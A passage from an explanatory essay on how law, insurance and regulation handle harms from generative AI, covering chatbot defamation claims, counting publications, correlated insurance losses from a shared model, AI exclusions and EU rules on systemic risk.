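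To prove malice, Starbuck relies partly on the chatbot's output stating that Google had deliberately biased it against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this theory, which the judge called "sensational" but thought it was too early to reject. Such output is weak evidence, however many users receive it, because a model can generate false claims about its own training as easily as about a person. Repetition would be better evidence of malice if Google had received a complaint, confirmed that the accusation against him was false and then let the model keep repeating it.

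US courts would also have to decide how to count the statements. They normally treat all copies of a newspaper edition as a single publication, which allows a single claim, but treat separate communications to different people as separate publications. A chatbot that gives many people the same text in private fits neither rule neatly. If courts counted each answer separately, there could be thousands of claims, and every new answer could restart the time limit for suing.

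Because the replies are private, the person they defame may not know how many there were, but testing can give an estimate. If the accusation appears in 300 of 1,000 test replies, and the company's records show 40,000 people asked about that person, roughly 12,000 of them probably saw it. This assumes the test questions resemble the real ones and the model hasn't changed. The estimate could help a court judge the damage to the person's reputation, though it wouldn't show how many readers believed the accusation.

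### Why insurers worry about shared faults

An insurer can cover many separate accidents because most customers don't have one in any given year. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies each have a 1 per cent yearly risk of a $1 million claim. The insurer needs about $10 million a year to pay claims, plus a reserve for bad years. If all the pharmacies use the same model and one wrong answer leads to a claim against each of them, the insurer needs $1 billion at once. Insuring pharmacies in other cities or countries doesn't reduce this risk if they use that model too.

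How much an insurer pays depends largely on whether the policy treats the claims as one event or many. Suppose forty patients each win the same amount, and the policy pays up to £1 million per event after the customer has paid the first £100,000, with no yearly limit.

| Each patient wins | Insurer pays if this is one event | Insurer pays if these are forty events |
|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | £1 million | nothing |
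| £500,000 | £1 million | £16 million |

Insurance policies often group claims that share a cause, but lawyers could dispute whether that cause was the model's training or each separate answer. Either side may benefit from grouping, as the table shows.

Some insurers have decided not to take on the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, another removes cover only for claims such as defamation, and a third applies to product liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. In July 2026 Claims Journal reported that insurers' interest in AI exclusions was growing.

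An exclusion means the insurer doesn't have to pay, but the pharmacy is still liable. If the pharmacy can't pay, its patients may get nothing unless they can claim against the developer, which the new EU rules allow when the model is defective.

### Losses that belong to nobody in particular

Courts award damages to someone who has suffered a loss, so they mostly cannot remedy a narrowing of what a population knows, which injures nobody in particular. The closest allegation in the states' suits against OpenAI is that ChatGPT harms critical thinking. But that allegation concerns individual users, whose reasoning could get worse without becoming more like anyone else's.

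A regulator could act even if nobody has been injured. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to society as a whole. A regulator might interpret this to include a narrowing of what people know. The Act also requires these developers to report serious incidents, but it defines them by consequences such as death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights, so giving a million people the same answer would not qualify if it caused none of these.

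Financial regulators have come closer to treating sameness itself as a risk. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates them internationally, warned in 2024 that wide use of similar AI models could make markets move together. It has since studied how authorities could monitor financial firms' dependence on the same AI suppliers. Such monitoring would not show whether models from different suppliers make the same mistakes.

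Neither the AI Act nor the product liability directive specifically requires developers to measure how similar their models' answers are, or to publish the results. If a company sent its model a thousand requests about the causes of inflation and found the same five causes in every reply, that would not be an injury it had to compensate or a serious incident it had to report.
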